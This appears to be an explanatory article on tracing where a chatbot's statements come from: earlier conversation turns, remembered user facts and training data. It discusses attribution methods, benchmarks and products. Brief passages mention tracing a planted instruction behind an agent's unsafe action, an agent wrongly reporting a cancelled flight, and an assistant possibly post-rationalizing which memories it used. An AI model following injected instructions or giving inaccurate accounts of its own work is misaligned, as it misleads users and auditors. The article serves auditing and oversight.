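The main example is a conversation between a customer and an airline's agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. In turn 28, the agent tells the customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single pass ranks turn 27 highest, but that turn only confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist instead reaches turn 24, where the agent had worked out that the customer was eligible. Turn 24 depends on the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and on an insurance field in a tool result in turn 9. The agent had found that result through a series of lookups that began with the user ID from turn 3. The trace therefore ends at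 two of the customer's own messages, turns 3 and 23, and someone checking the refund can see both the reason and the insurance record in it.

With the under-seven remark included, a trace of "entry is free for your child" might go like this:

1. The search result scores 0.12, thanks to passage 2, and the under-seven remark scores 0.11. The question about Monday scores 0.05, which is below the cutoff of 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.102, so its link to the statement goes.
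2. From the search result, the trace jumps to the search query. The words about trams and young children lead to the remark, and "Monday" leads to the parent's question.
3. The remark leads to the parent's first message, with "six-year-old" in it.
4. Both remaining turns are user messages, so the trace ends.

This trace connects the new fact to the parent's words, but it includes passage 2 only as an intermediate step, even though the price rule came from that passage and not from the parent's messages. The link from the search result to the query explains why the system found the page, not why the museum lets young children in free. A parent can check the price in passage 2 and see in the first message how the chatbot knew the child's age.

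In their annotation instructions, Tang and colleagues distinguish four roles that an earlier turn may play. It may supply a value that the later text uses, as "six-year-old" does. It may select among several options, as the child's love of trams does if it led the chatbot to choose this museum. It may be the request that triggered the later turn, or it may only give a general motive, which annotators leave out. The finished graphs record each link and the quoted words, but not the role those words played. A chatbot would also need the role to write "because you mentioned trams".

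Some weaknesses come from the steps themselves. Step 5 explains a whole assistant turn even when only a few words of it mattered, so if the under-seven remark had also included a weather forecast, the trace could lead to the source of the forecast. Because the cutoff is relative, the method always keeps the strongest link, however weak. Even the sentence about 1881 would get a trace, probably to the parent's remark about trams, although neither the parent nor the passages supplied the fact.

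### Asking about one aspect at a time

Another approach lets the person say what they want explained. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) adds an auditor's question to the input. When an agent cancels a flight booking, the method should point to the policy if the auditor asks which policy allowed the cancellation, and to the customer's request if the auditor asks where the booking number came from. The paper's benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 such questions about agents' actions.

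Their method uses small open models to compare the action with an alternative that leaves out the aspect the auditor asks about, and then favours text related to the question. One test kept the conversation and action the same but asked about a different aspect. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.671 to 0.355, so the ranking depends on what the auditor asks. The full system, which combines three small models, put the right source first 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models they simply prompted for an answer.

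Other work on agents traces each action to a single main source. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels more than 1,300 records of agents' work this way, and adds a chain of further steps for some unsafe actions. This format suits a search for the planted instruction behind an attack, but for the free-entry statement it would force the annotator to choose between the child's age and the price rule. An earlier study, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), used only eight constructed records, so benchmarks of this size are new.

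### How the reference graphs were made

To test Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, which has 3,970 target spans (short pieces of assistant text) from 685 conversations in which assistants call tools. Each span comes with a reference graph of the earlier turns it depends on. Of the conversations, 109 come from ConFETTI and cover subjects such as travel, insurance and banking. The other 576 come from TauBench and are simulated conversations with airline and retail agents. The longest path from a span to its source averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, with a maximum of 17.

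Language models did most of the annotation:

1. GPT-5.4 chose five to eight spans per conversation, favouring specific facts with a clear path to an earlier turn.
2. GPT-5.4 and three newer OpenAI models each drew a graph for every span.
3. Software checked the graphs for formal errors, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the turn it cites. It found at least one in 18.9% of GPT-5.4's graphs.
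4. For most spans, a majority vote among the models' graphs chose the final one. One of the researchers settled 52 disputed or borderline cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph.

No person drew a graph from scratch. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and found 95% correct or nearly so, but they did this before the other models redrew the graphs. The final graphs have no formal errors, though their links could still be wrong. The three newer models agreed closely on which turns belonged in a graph (F1 of 0.91 to 0.93). However, they followed the same instructions and come from the same company, so they may share mistakes.

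GPT-5.4 chose the spans by looking for statements with a clear source in the conversation, so MTCABench contains few sentences like the one about 1881. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how often Tokengeist would wrongly trace a fact from training to a source in the conversation.

### What recursion adds

Tang and colleagues used some conversations to choose settings and tested on the remaining 3,592 spans. Source recall is the share of original sources that the method finds, where an original source is a turn at which a path in the reference graph ends. With average attention as the scorer, source recall was 11% to 38% for a single pass and 82% to 94% for Tokengeist, depending on the model and collection. With average attention or AT2, recursion raised edge F1, which measures how well the links match, by 23 to 44 percentage points.

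A method could find more sources simply by returning more turns, but any wrong turns would lower its node F1. For Llama-3.1-8B with average attention, node F1 rose from 44% to 81% on ConFETTI and from 24% to 68% on TauBench.

As the theory predicts, Tokengeist helped most on longer chains and on spans with several sources. A single pass did well on spans one link from their source, but on longer chains its edge F1 was below 35%, while Tokengeist reached 70%. On spans with several sources, a single pass scored 23% and Tokengeist 52%.

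Tokengeist also helped find where errors came from. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel, but the agent reported cancelling the flight. The reference trace for that report leads to the original request, which the agent was still following. Across errors of this general kind, the F1 for finding the misleading source rose from 0.16 to 0.66 with average attention.

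Part of the gain comes from step 4, which jumps from a tool result to the call that produced it. The annotation rules require the same link, so Tokengeist scores higher partly because it shares a rule with the answer key. Tang and colleagues measured this effect by adding the rule to a single pass without recursion. The table gives averages over four models, with average attention as the scorer.

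| | Single pass | Single pass with tool rule | Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall, ConFETTI | 33.7% | 52.0% | 91.9% |
| Source recall, TauBench | 15.4% | 16.2% | 86.9% |
| Edge F1, ConFETTI | 38.4% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| Edge F1, TauBench | 18.8% | 30.4% | 52.5% |

The rule accounts for more than half of the gain in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. It accounts for much less of the gain in source recall, and almost none on TauBench. Tracing a statement back to the user's words depends on recursion into assistant turns.

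Distance alone doesn't explain why a single pass fails, either. On ConFETTI, among sources at most four turns before the span, a single pass found 65% of those one link away but only 30% of those two or three links away. Tokengeist found about 90% of each group.

Two other scorers test whether the result depends on attention. With ContextCite's removal tests, Tokengeist's edge F1 on ConFETTI was 65% to 67%, against 66% to 73% with average attention. The other scorer only compares the meaning of texts and uses no information from inside the model. With recursion, its source recall still rose from 59% to 81% on ConFETTI and from 40% to 77% on TauBench, although its edge F1 stayed low, at 37% and 15%. A method can therefore find most of the original sources just by following similar text backwards, so high source recall is weak evidence about what happened inside the model.

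All of these conversations contain many tool calls, and nearly all the long chains pass through those calls. Tang and colleagues leave open how well recursion works in ordinary conversation without tools. The tram conversation falls in between, with one search and some chat. A long discussion of where to take a child, with the plan changing gradually over twenty messages, would be a harder test because no tool call would mark where information entered.

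### Available information and actual influence

GPT-4.1 agents wrote the assistant turns in TauBench, but Tang and colleagues traced them with other models of at most 8 billion parameters. As with AttnTrace and GPT-5, this doesn't require the original model's attention weights, but it shows how the smaller model reads the transcript, not how GPT-4.1 wrote its turns. Such a trace shows where the information was available, but GPT-4.1 may have taken it from somewhere else.

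To check how much this matters, Tang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the assistant turns and then trace their own text. Recursion still did clearly better, raising Llama's edge F1 on ConFETTI from 53% to 83%. In the 36 turns they checked, the attention read afterwards almost exactly matched the attention during writing. But the models reproduced only about half of the recorded tool calls, and a span could count only if its whole path survived. That left 242 to 398 spans per model and collection, with shorter chains than usual.

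Liu and colleagues also found that some small models ranked the annotated sources better than the model that had taken the action, even though the small models were less likely to choose the same actions. They take this as support for using small models as tracers. The result also suggests that the annotations record what a careful reader can follow in a transcript, which may not be what the acting model relied on. Liu and colleagues say that their traces describe the visible history, not the model's internal computation.

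Replaying the conversation gets closer to measuring actual influence. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Turn Surgery, which replaces one assistant turn with "Acknowledged", sends the user's recorded messages again, and has the model rewrite all its later replies. Unlike a removal test on the final context, this lets the change spread through intermediate turns. The paper applies the method to 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it got the whole task in one message. On average, the final score stayed the same for 57.6% of replaced turns, improved for 31.5% and fell for 10.8%.

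In one of the models, Qwen3-14B, the attention a turn received did not distinguish turns whose replacement improved the score from turns whose replacement left it unchanged. This is a reason for caution about traces built on attention, but it does not test them directly, because the score can stay the same while the content changes, as when one wrong answer replaces another. The effects also varied between runs. Of 60 replacements with large effects, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

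Li and colleagues edited only assistant turns, but the same procedure would work on a user's message. An experimenter could change "my six-year-old, who loves trams" to "my child", run the search again and let the chatbot rewrite its replies. If the chatbot still recommended the Tram Museum in most of several runs, the remark about trams probably wasn't needed to prompt the recommendation. If it still promised free entry, it would be assuming an age that the edited conversation didn't give. The replay can't show how different replies might have changed the parent's later questions, because those messages stay fixed.

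## Showing which remembered facts about the user shaped a response

Suppose the parent mentioned the child's age and love of trams in a chat last month, and today asks only, "What's open on Monday?" If the chatbot replies that the Tram Museum is open and free for the child, it must have remembered or guessed the age. A trace that covers only today's conversation can't show the source, because the parent didn't mention the age today.

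### How an old conversation reaches a new reply

Assistants carry facts about the user from one chat to the next by saving notes, searching old chats, or both. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes under separate topics during a chat and can search earlier conversations using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's notes have changed. In 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that compiles notes from many past chats. The version released in June 2026 also revises notes as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore is later updated to describe the trip as past.

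Such a note may contain words the user never wrote and may combine several conversations, so tracing a remembered fact to the user's own words requires going from the note to the chats behind it. Notes can also go out of date. If the parent said a year ago that the child was six, the child may now be seven and have to pay.

When a new message arrives, the software selects notes or old chats that seem likely to help and adds them to the context. The parent sees none of this, so they can't tell whether the child's age came from a note or a guess unless the system reports what it used.

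### The TREC task

Since 2023, TREC has run a research task on this problem, the Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT). *TREC iKAT 2023* (Aliannejadi, Abbasiantaeb et al., 2024) describes the first year. Each test user has a list of short personal statements, which systems treat as facts collected in earlier conversations. At each turn, a system must pick out the statements that bear on the user's message, find passages in a collection of about 117 million, and write a reply. The same question can need different answers for different users. For example, almond milk might suit a vegan looking for an alternative to cow's milk, but not someone with a nut allergy.

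The rules for 2023 and 2024 also required every reply to cite at least one passage. A full submission therefore lists both the personal and public sources needed for the free-entry statement.

Two groups judge which statements are relevant. The organizers, who write most of the material, label each turn as they create it. At least two of them judge every turn, and a third settles disagreements. NIST's assessors later judge a selection of the turns. In 2023, systems ranked the statements, and the main score, nDCG@3, ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when relevant statements were in the top three. The best system scored 0.73 by the assessors' labels and 0.64 by the organizers'. The systems ranked in much the same order under both sets of labels.

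In 2024, the task became a yes-or-no decision about each statement. Aliannejadi, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues report in *TREC iKAT 2024* that the organizers judged all 218 turns and found 175 relevant statements, while the assessors judged only 114 turns and found 201. The assessors must therefore have accepted at least 26 statements that the organizers had rejected.

*TREC iKAT 2025* (Aliannejadi, Lupart and colleagues, 2026) describes the third year of iKAT, which had 17 conversations, 188 turns and nine invented users. Each conversation came with about 20 personal statements, of which about eight were relevant at some point. For the first time, the same user could appear in two conversations, and information from the first could matter in the second. In one example, a user plans to study in Germany, and the system later suggests a holiday there, beginning its reply with "Since you plan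 to study in Germany".

The two groups' labels led to very different scores in 2025. The table shows the run that came first by each set of labels.

| | Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' top run | Assessors | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Assessors' top run | Organizers | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Organizers' top run | Assessors | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Organizers' top run | Organizers | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

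The organizers' top run found every statement they considered relevant, but on average only 41% of the statements the assessors considered relevant. All 22 runs had higher precision and lower recall by the assessors' labels, as expected if the assessors accepted more statements. The organizers may have had particular statements in mind when they wrote each turn, while the assessors were new to it. For the parent's question about Monday, a strict judge might accept only the child's age and love of trams, while a generous one might also accept that the family has no car. People will also disagree about how much belongs on a list shown to users.

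These labels also can't show whether a statement affected the reply. Eleven of the 22 runs received identical scores for choosing statements, presumably because they submitted the same choices. One of them was a baseline that used no personal statements in its search query or its answer. Its list of relevant statements scored as well as the other ten lists, even though it had no effect on the answer.

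A second baseline was the same except that it used the statements. Assessors gave this personalized version an overall score of 0.61 and the other 0.42 in live conversations with a simulated user. On the scripted conversations, however, the personalized version covered slightly less of the key information that assessors had extracted from relevant passages (9.2% against 11.0%). Comparing the two baselines comes closer to measuring the statements' influence, but they differ by the whole list, so the comparison can't show which statement mattered.

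### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

In 2026, ChatGPT began showing users some of the remembered information that shaped its replies. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since 15 January, paying users who ask about something from an old chat have seen that chat as a source they can open. On 5 May, OpenAI introduced "memory sources", which cover personalized replies more broadly. A Sources icon below the reply opens a list of relevant saved memories, past chats and custom instructions, which are standing directions from the user. Plus and Pro subscribers may also see files and emails from a connected Gmail account.

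According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can open a listed source, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark the item as not relevant, depending on the source. Deleting one item may not remove the fact, because a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the original.

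OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) warns that ChatGPT's memory sources "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". For example, the list of sources may include only some of the most relevant past chats, not all those that ChatGPT searched and referenced. Users can also read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it too leaves out some details, including some whose sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

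OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how ChatGPT compiles the list. VentureBeat describes the list as context reported by the model, separate from the logs that companies keep of what their systems retrieve, and warns that the two records could conflict. A conflict would be a serious problem for an auditor, who would have to decide which record to believe. But even a partial list can help a parent who only wants to find and correct a wrong age.

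What Claude shows the user about a remembered fact depends on whether the fact came from a search of old chats or from its saved notes. A search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and the reply cites and links to the original chats. Users can read, edit and delete the saved notes in the settings, but Anthropic doesn't mention any list of the notes used for a particular reply. The parent could therefore find a note giving the child's age but not learn whether Claude had used it today.

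Google promises only that Gemini will try to reference or explain the information it used from connected sources, and suggests that users ask if it doesn't. 9to5Google (2026) gives the example "Did you use any info from past chats". Gemini's answer could be a post-rationalization, and a user would need a record of what the software retrieved to check it.

### Retrieved, relevant or influential

An item on one of these lists might be there for any of three reasons:

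- The system retrieved it, meaning that the software fetched it and put it into the context.
- It was relevant, meaning that a reader would agree that it bears on the question.
- It changed the answer, meaning that the reply would have been different without it.

Suppose the chatbot has three notes about the parent and retrieves all of them for the question about Monday.

| Note | Relevant? | Did it change the answer? |
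|---|---|---|
| The child is six | Yes | Probably, unless today's message also gives the age |
| The family is vegetarian | No | Probably not |
| The parent teaches history | No | Possibly, by prompting the sentence about 1881 |

A list of remembered facts chosen for relevance would leave out the history note. The note has nothing to do with Monday opening hours, but it might explain why the reply mentions the first electric tram line.

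A log can show that a remembered fact was retrieved, and people can judge whether it was relevant, as they do in iKAT. Only a comparison with replies written without the fact can show that it changed the answer. OpenAI describes memory sources both as context "used" to personalize a reply and as information that "contributed" to it, so its wording covers more than one of these claims.

### Repeating the question without the remembered fact

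A user can run a removal test on a remembered fact without access to the model. ChatGPT's temporary chats are useful for this because they don't create or update memories, so one run can't influence the next. Before starting one, the user chooses whether it may use existing memories. The test could go as follows:

1. Ask the question in ten temporary chats with personalization on, and count how many replies promise free entry.
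2. Ask it in ten more with personalization off. If the count barely changes, the promise probably didn't depend on anything remembered.
3. If the count does change, remove the note about the child's age, along with any other copies of the fact, and repeat step 1.

Step 3 is necessary because turning personalization off also removes custom instructions and plugins. If nine of ten replies promise free entry with the note and only one of ten does without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting each statement separately helps show which ones the note affected. The same replies might recommend the Tram Museum eight times out of ten with or without the note, in which case the child's age affected the price but not the choice of museum.

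Other assistants offer rougher versions of the test. Gemini's "Try without personalization" option regenerates a reply, but a single new reply may differ by chance. Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat before sending the first message, which also stops Claude from searching past chats. However, ordinary chats with memory on can add new notes, so later runs may draw on earlier ones.

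Removing every copy of a fact is difficult. The child's age may be in a saved memory, the memory summary, several chats (including archived ones), a file and an email. If any copy remains, the reply may stay the same even if the deleted note shaped the original. OpenAI also warns that deletions may not take effect immediately. The longer the user waits, the more likely something else is to change. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May and again on 24 June, within two months of releasing it.

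Deleting real memories is also a drastic way to run a test. The user could instead change the saved age from six to nine, repeat the question and then change it back. If the chatbot relies on the note, its reply should no longer include free entry, though an old chat that still gives the age as six could interfere.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by creating two test accounts whose histories differ by one fact and asking both the question at the same time. The auditor doesn't have to delete anything from either account. The result applies to the system in general, though, and can't establish what happened in one parent's original reply.

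### When the fact changes only the search

OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a better web search query. For example, it may use a person's location or diet when they want a restaurant. The detail can affect the answer without appearing in it. If the system has a note that the child loves trams, it might search for "tram attractions open on Monday" and find the Tram Museum. The reply would cite the museum's page without mentioning the note.

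A test can detect this influence only if it repeats the search, as with a remark made earlier in the same conversation. The user's test repeats the search automatically, but an engineer who tests the note inside the system has to rerun the search deliberately.

A list of sources could also miss the note if the software compiles the list from the text given to the model that writes the reply. To prevent this, the system should store each search query with the notes that supplied its words. The log could then show that the opening hours came from the museum's page and that the remark about trams led the system to that page.

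Personal statements may have only a small effect on the search. In iKAT 2025, the baseline that added them to its queries scored 0.390 for the quality of its top five passages, and the one without them scored 0.380. But those scores are averages over all the judged turns, including many where no personal statement mattered, and two searches can score about the same while returning different pages.

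### The privacy cost of the record

A record of which personal facts shaped a reply is itself personal information. If the parent shares the museum conversation with a friend, a full list of sources might reveal an email or an unrelated chat. OpenAI therefore leaves memory sources out of shared conversations, so the friend can't see why the chatbot treated entry as free.

Hiding the list doesn't hide facts that are in the reply. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, ChatGPT recommends places to drink tea and begins by naming a tea house the user visits often. Anyone who is sent that conversation learns about the habit. The sentence "Entry is free because your child is six" shows the parent which fact the reply used, but it also reveals the child's age to everyone else who reads it.

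A fact can also remain in records after the user deletes it. OpenAI can keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days, which it says helps with debugging and safety. At Anthropic, deleting a chat doesn't delete the notes Claude made from it. In workplace accounts, the owner can't view or edit an employee's individual memories, but standard exports of conversation history include them.

By default, Claude doesn't save notes on sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves certain details, including immigration status. A provenance log that copied the user's words could store this information anyway. A builder can reduce the risk by logging a reference to the note or message instead of its text. If the user deletes the original, the reference no longer retrieves any text, which protects the user but prevents an auditor from checking that part of the trace.

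## Tracing facts that came from the model's training

The last sentence of the tram reply, "The first electric tram line opened near Berlin in 1881", has no source in the conversation. Unless this was a guess, the fact came from the model's weights. To trace it further, an experimenter first has to confirm that the model can recall the fact without help. The next step, looking for the training documents the fact came from, is much harder.

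### Asking without the passages

The simplest check is to ask about the first electric tram line with no search results, stored notes or earlier turns in the context. If the model names Berlin and 1881 in most of several runs, the fact is in its weights. The check works only if the question doesn't contain the answer, because a model could answer yes to "Did the first electric tram line open in 1881?" even if its weights held nothing about trams.

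In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) asked 31 open models for six kinds of facts, including capitals, official languages and book authors. Within each family of models, larger models recalled the facts more often. In the Pythia family, the share of correct answers rose from 13% for the model with 160 million parameters (weights) to 53% for the one with 12 billion. The best of the newer Ministral-3 base models reached 78%.

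A correct answer shows that the model could have written the statement from memory. That is nearly enough to conclude that the 1881 sentence came from memory, because the context offered no other source. But Abbas and colleagues found that a model can know a fact and still take it from the passage, so a correct answer isn't enough to show that the Monday opening came from memory.

### Contradicting what the model knows

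An experimenter can test whether a model answers from memory or from the context by making the two disagree. Abbas and colleagues did this by altering retrieved passages, and Fouilhé and colleagues did it with very short prompts. For example, Fouilhé and colleagues told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They counted "Warsaw" as an answer from memory and "London" as an answer from the context. They paired countries with the capitals of other countries to make 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, and built smaller sets for the other five kinds of fact.

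On average, the models gave the remembered answer instead of the one in the context 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders. The figure for founders is misleading on its own, because many of the smaller models couldn't name the founders even without a contradiction and so had no remembered answer to give. This is why the question should first be asked without passages.

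Larger models kept to their memory more often. Seventeen of the 31 models also did so more often when answering about countries that people write about a lot, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The extra training that turns a base model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3's Instruct models.

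The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, switching between a question and the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could change the share of answers that came from memory by 95 percentage points. Irrelevant text also had large effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one Pythia model went from following the context 29% of the time to 93%. In other model families, the same text often made models follow the context less.

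The result of a contradiction test therefore applies only to the prompt tested. To test the Monday statement, an experimenter should change only the opening day in passage 1 and leave the rest of the prompt as it was, including the operator's instructions, the parent's messages and the other passage.

These tests also create conflicts between the model's memory and its context. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in the text that real systems retrieve, and that constructed datasets exaggerate their importance.

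### When memory and passage agree

If passage 1 states that the museum is open on Monday and the model also learned this in training, the reply will be the same whichever source the model used. Changing the passage to contradict the model's memory doesn't show which source it used originally, because the model might answer from memory when the two agree and switch to the passage only when they differ. An experimenter can look inside the model for attention heads that favour memory or context, but otherwise can only compare results over many questions.

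Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, did this by making memory useless while keeping the passage just as informative. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept these versions coherent. For example, if the original divided 14 casualties into nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers also had to add up.

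Both versions contain everything a model needs to answer the questions, except for some that it should decline to answer. A model that relied only on the document should do equally well on both, but none of the nine models did. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and the drop was statistically significant for every model. The largest drop for a single type of question was 15.7 points. Accuracy fell in all nine models, and significantly in six, even when the document stated the answer outright. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model tested, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% over all the questions.

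When the models got a reasoning question wrong in the fictitious version, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, which suggests that they had not been copying remembered answers. Tighidet and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Familiar names may make a document easier to follow.

Memory can thus help a model read a passage that already contains the answer. The model may have used both the passage and its weights for the Monday statement. An average over 1,200 questions can't show how much each contributed to one reply.

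### Searching the training data for matching text

Once the experimenter knows that the 1881 fact is in the weights, the most direct way to look for its origin is to search the training data for the words of the reply. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

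It is fast because its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows. Finding a phrase is then much like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and unusual. A reply of 458 tokens keeps up to 23 of them.
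3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches into one highlight, and merges snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

The search took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply across 98 replies, which averaged 458 tokens. In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights the phrase, and the user can open a matching document and usually find the address of the original web page.

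Text matching compares wording, so it is unreliable for tracing facts. For the 1881 sentence, it might return a page about another city that contains "the first electric tram line opened" and miss an article saying that Siemens & Halske began running trams in Lichterfelde in May 1881. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports the same weakness for computer code. Renaming the variables in a long piece of code leaves only short matching fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

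The highlights can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping stretches can produce a highlight that never occurs whole in the data. If one page contains "the first electric tram line opened" and another contains "tram line opened near Berlin", the user sees "the first electric tram line opened near Berlin" as a single highlight, though neither page contains that phrase. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating a match as a cause of the reply or a citation for it.

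### Estimating a document's influence

Checking whether a document contributed, under Worledge and colleagues' counterfactual test, means retraining the model without it, which takes far too much computation for a large model. According to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), even approximate versions of the test require hundreds of training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model, without retraining. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the influence of a training document *d* on an answer to a question *q* as

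influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L(q) is the loss on the answer, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability, and L(d) is the loss on the document's text. The gradient ∇L of each loss lists how much that loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document also makes the answer more likely, and the influence is positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse discounts changes to weights that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

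A model with only two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the answer's gradient is (2, 1), document A's is (1, 0) and document B's is (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 2/4 = 0.5 and leaves B's at 1, so B becomes the more influential document.

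A real model has billions of weights. With 8 billion, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a method called TrackStar that replaces the formula with a comparison of two shorter lists:

score(d, q) = G(d) · G(q)

To get G, the method divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, so that a few large entries don't dominate. It then compresses the billions of entries to 65,536 numbers by mixing them at random, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. It uses an approximate Hessian, built from the gradients themselves, to reduce the weight of whatever the test questions have in common, such as their wording. Last, it scales the resulting vector to length one. Without this step, long, irrelevant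 documents often rank first because their gradients are large.

The researchers applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all of its training data, which contains 365 million passages, or about 160 billion tokens. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. OLMo's training data is nearly 30 times as large as this model's.

A method that works on a small collection can fail on one this large. TRAK, an earlier influence method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it had to pick out the right sentences from among about 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when it had to choose from 19.6 million sentences.

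### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to test whether the passages that state a fact are also the ones that make the model predict it. They took 5,415 facts, each phrased as a sentence to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar, ten with BM25 and ten with Gecko, a model that compares the meaning of texts. Another model judged whether each passage stated the fact. To measure a passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

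| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word matching was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a second experiment with Wikipedia sentences, those already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

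Many of the influential passages support a guess at the fact. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the statement that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. A reader shown this biography as the "source" would be baffled, although it may explain how the model reached its answer better than an obituary would.

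However, the extra training step measures what a passage would add to a model that has finished training, which may differ from what the passage taught the model during its original training. The gap between the passages that state a fact and those that influence the model's answer also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, so it may be smaller in today's much larger models.

Later work suggests that the choice of test explains part of BM25's lead. Jiao and colleagues argue that earlier tests favoured word matching, because the documents labelled as correct usually repeated the names in the question. They replaced some of those names with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google, so that shared words no longer identified the right documents. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, BM25 ranked 24% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while a method that compares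 gradients ranked 58% there. A simple comparison of the model's internal states reached 55%, so gradients aren't needed for much of the gain over BM25.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the rankings from 12 methods across seven models and five tasks. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately about which training documents mattered, but methods based on different kinds agreed little. Someone who asks where the model learned about 1881 may therefore get quite different lists of documents from word matching and from an influence estimate.

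### Facts that thousands of documents state

Histories of transport usually mention the opening of the first electric tram line, so suppose 5,000 training documents give its date. If just one of them were left out of training, the model would almost certainly still give the right date, so no single document passes the counterfactual test. Leaving out all 5,000 might make the model unable to give it. The two passages about free entry raised the same problem on a small scale.

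If all 5,000 documents contained the phrase in the reply, OLMoTrace would display ten of them at random. Each document would have a 1 in 500 chance of appearing, and another search could show ten different ones. Such a match shows that the model could have learned the fact in training, but not that it learned the fact from the displayed document.

Repetition also makes influence harder to estimate. Yu and colleagues trained a model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, but the facts contained made-up names that appeared only in the relevant documents, which is ideal for word matching.

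Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the standard loss. For each token in a training document,

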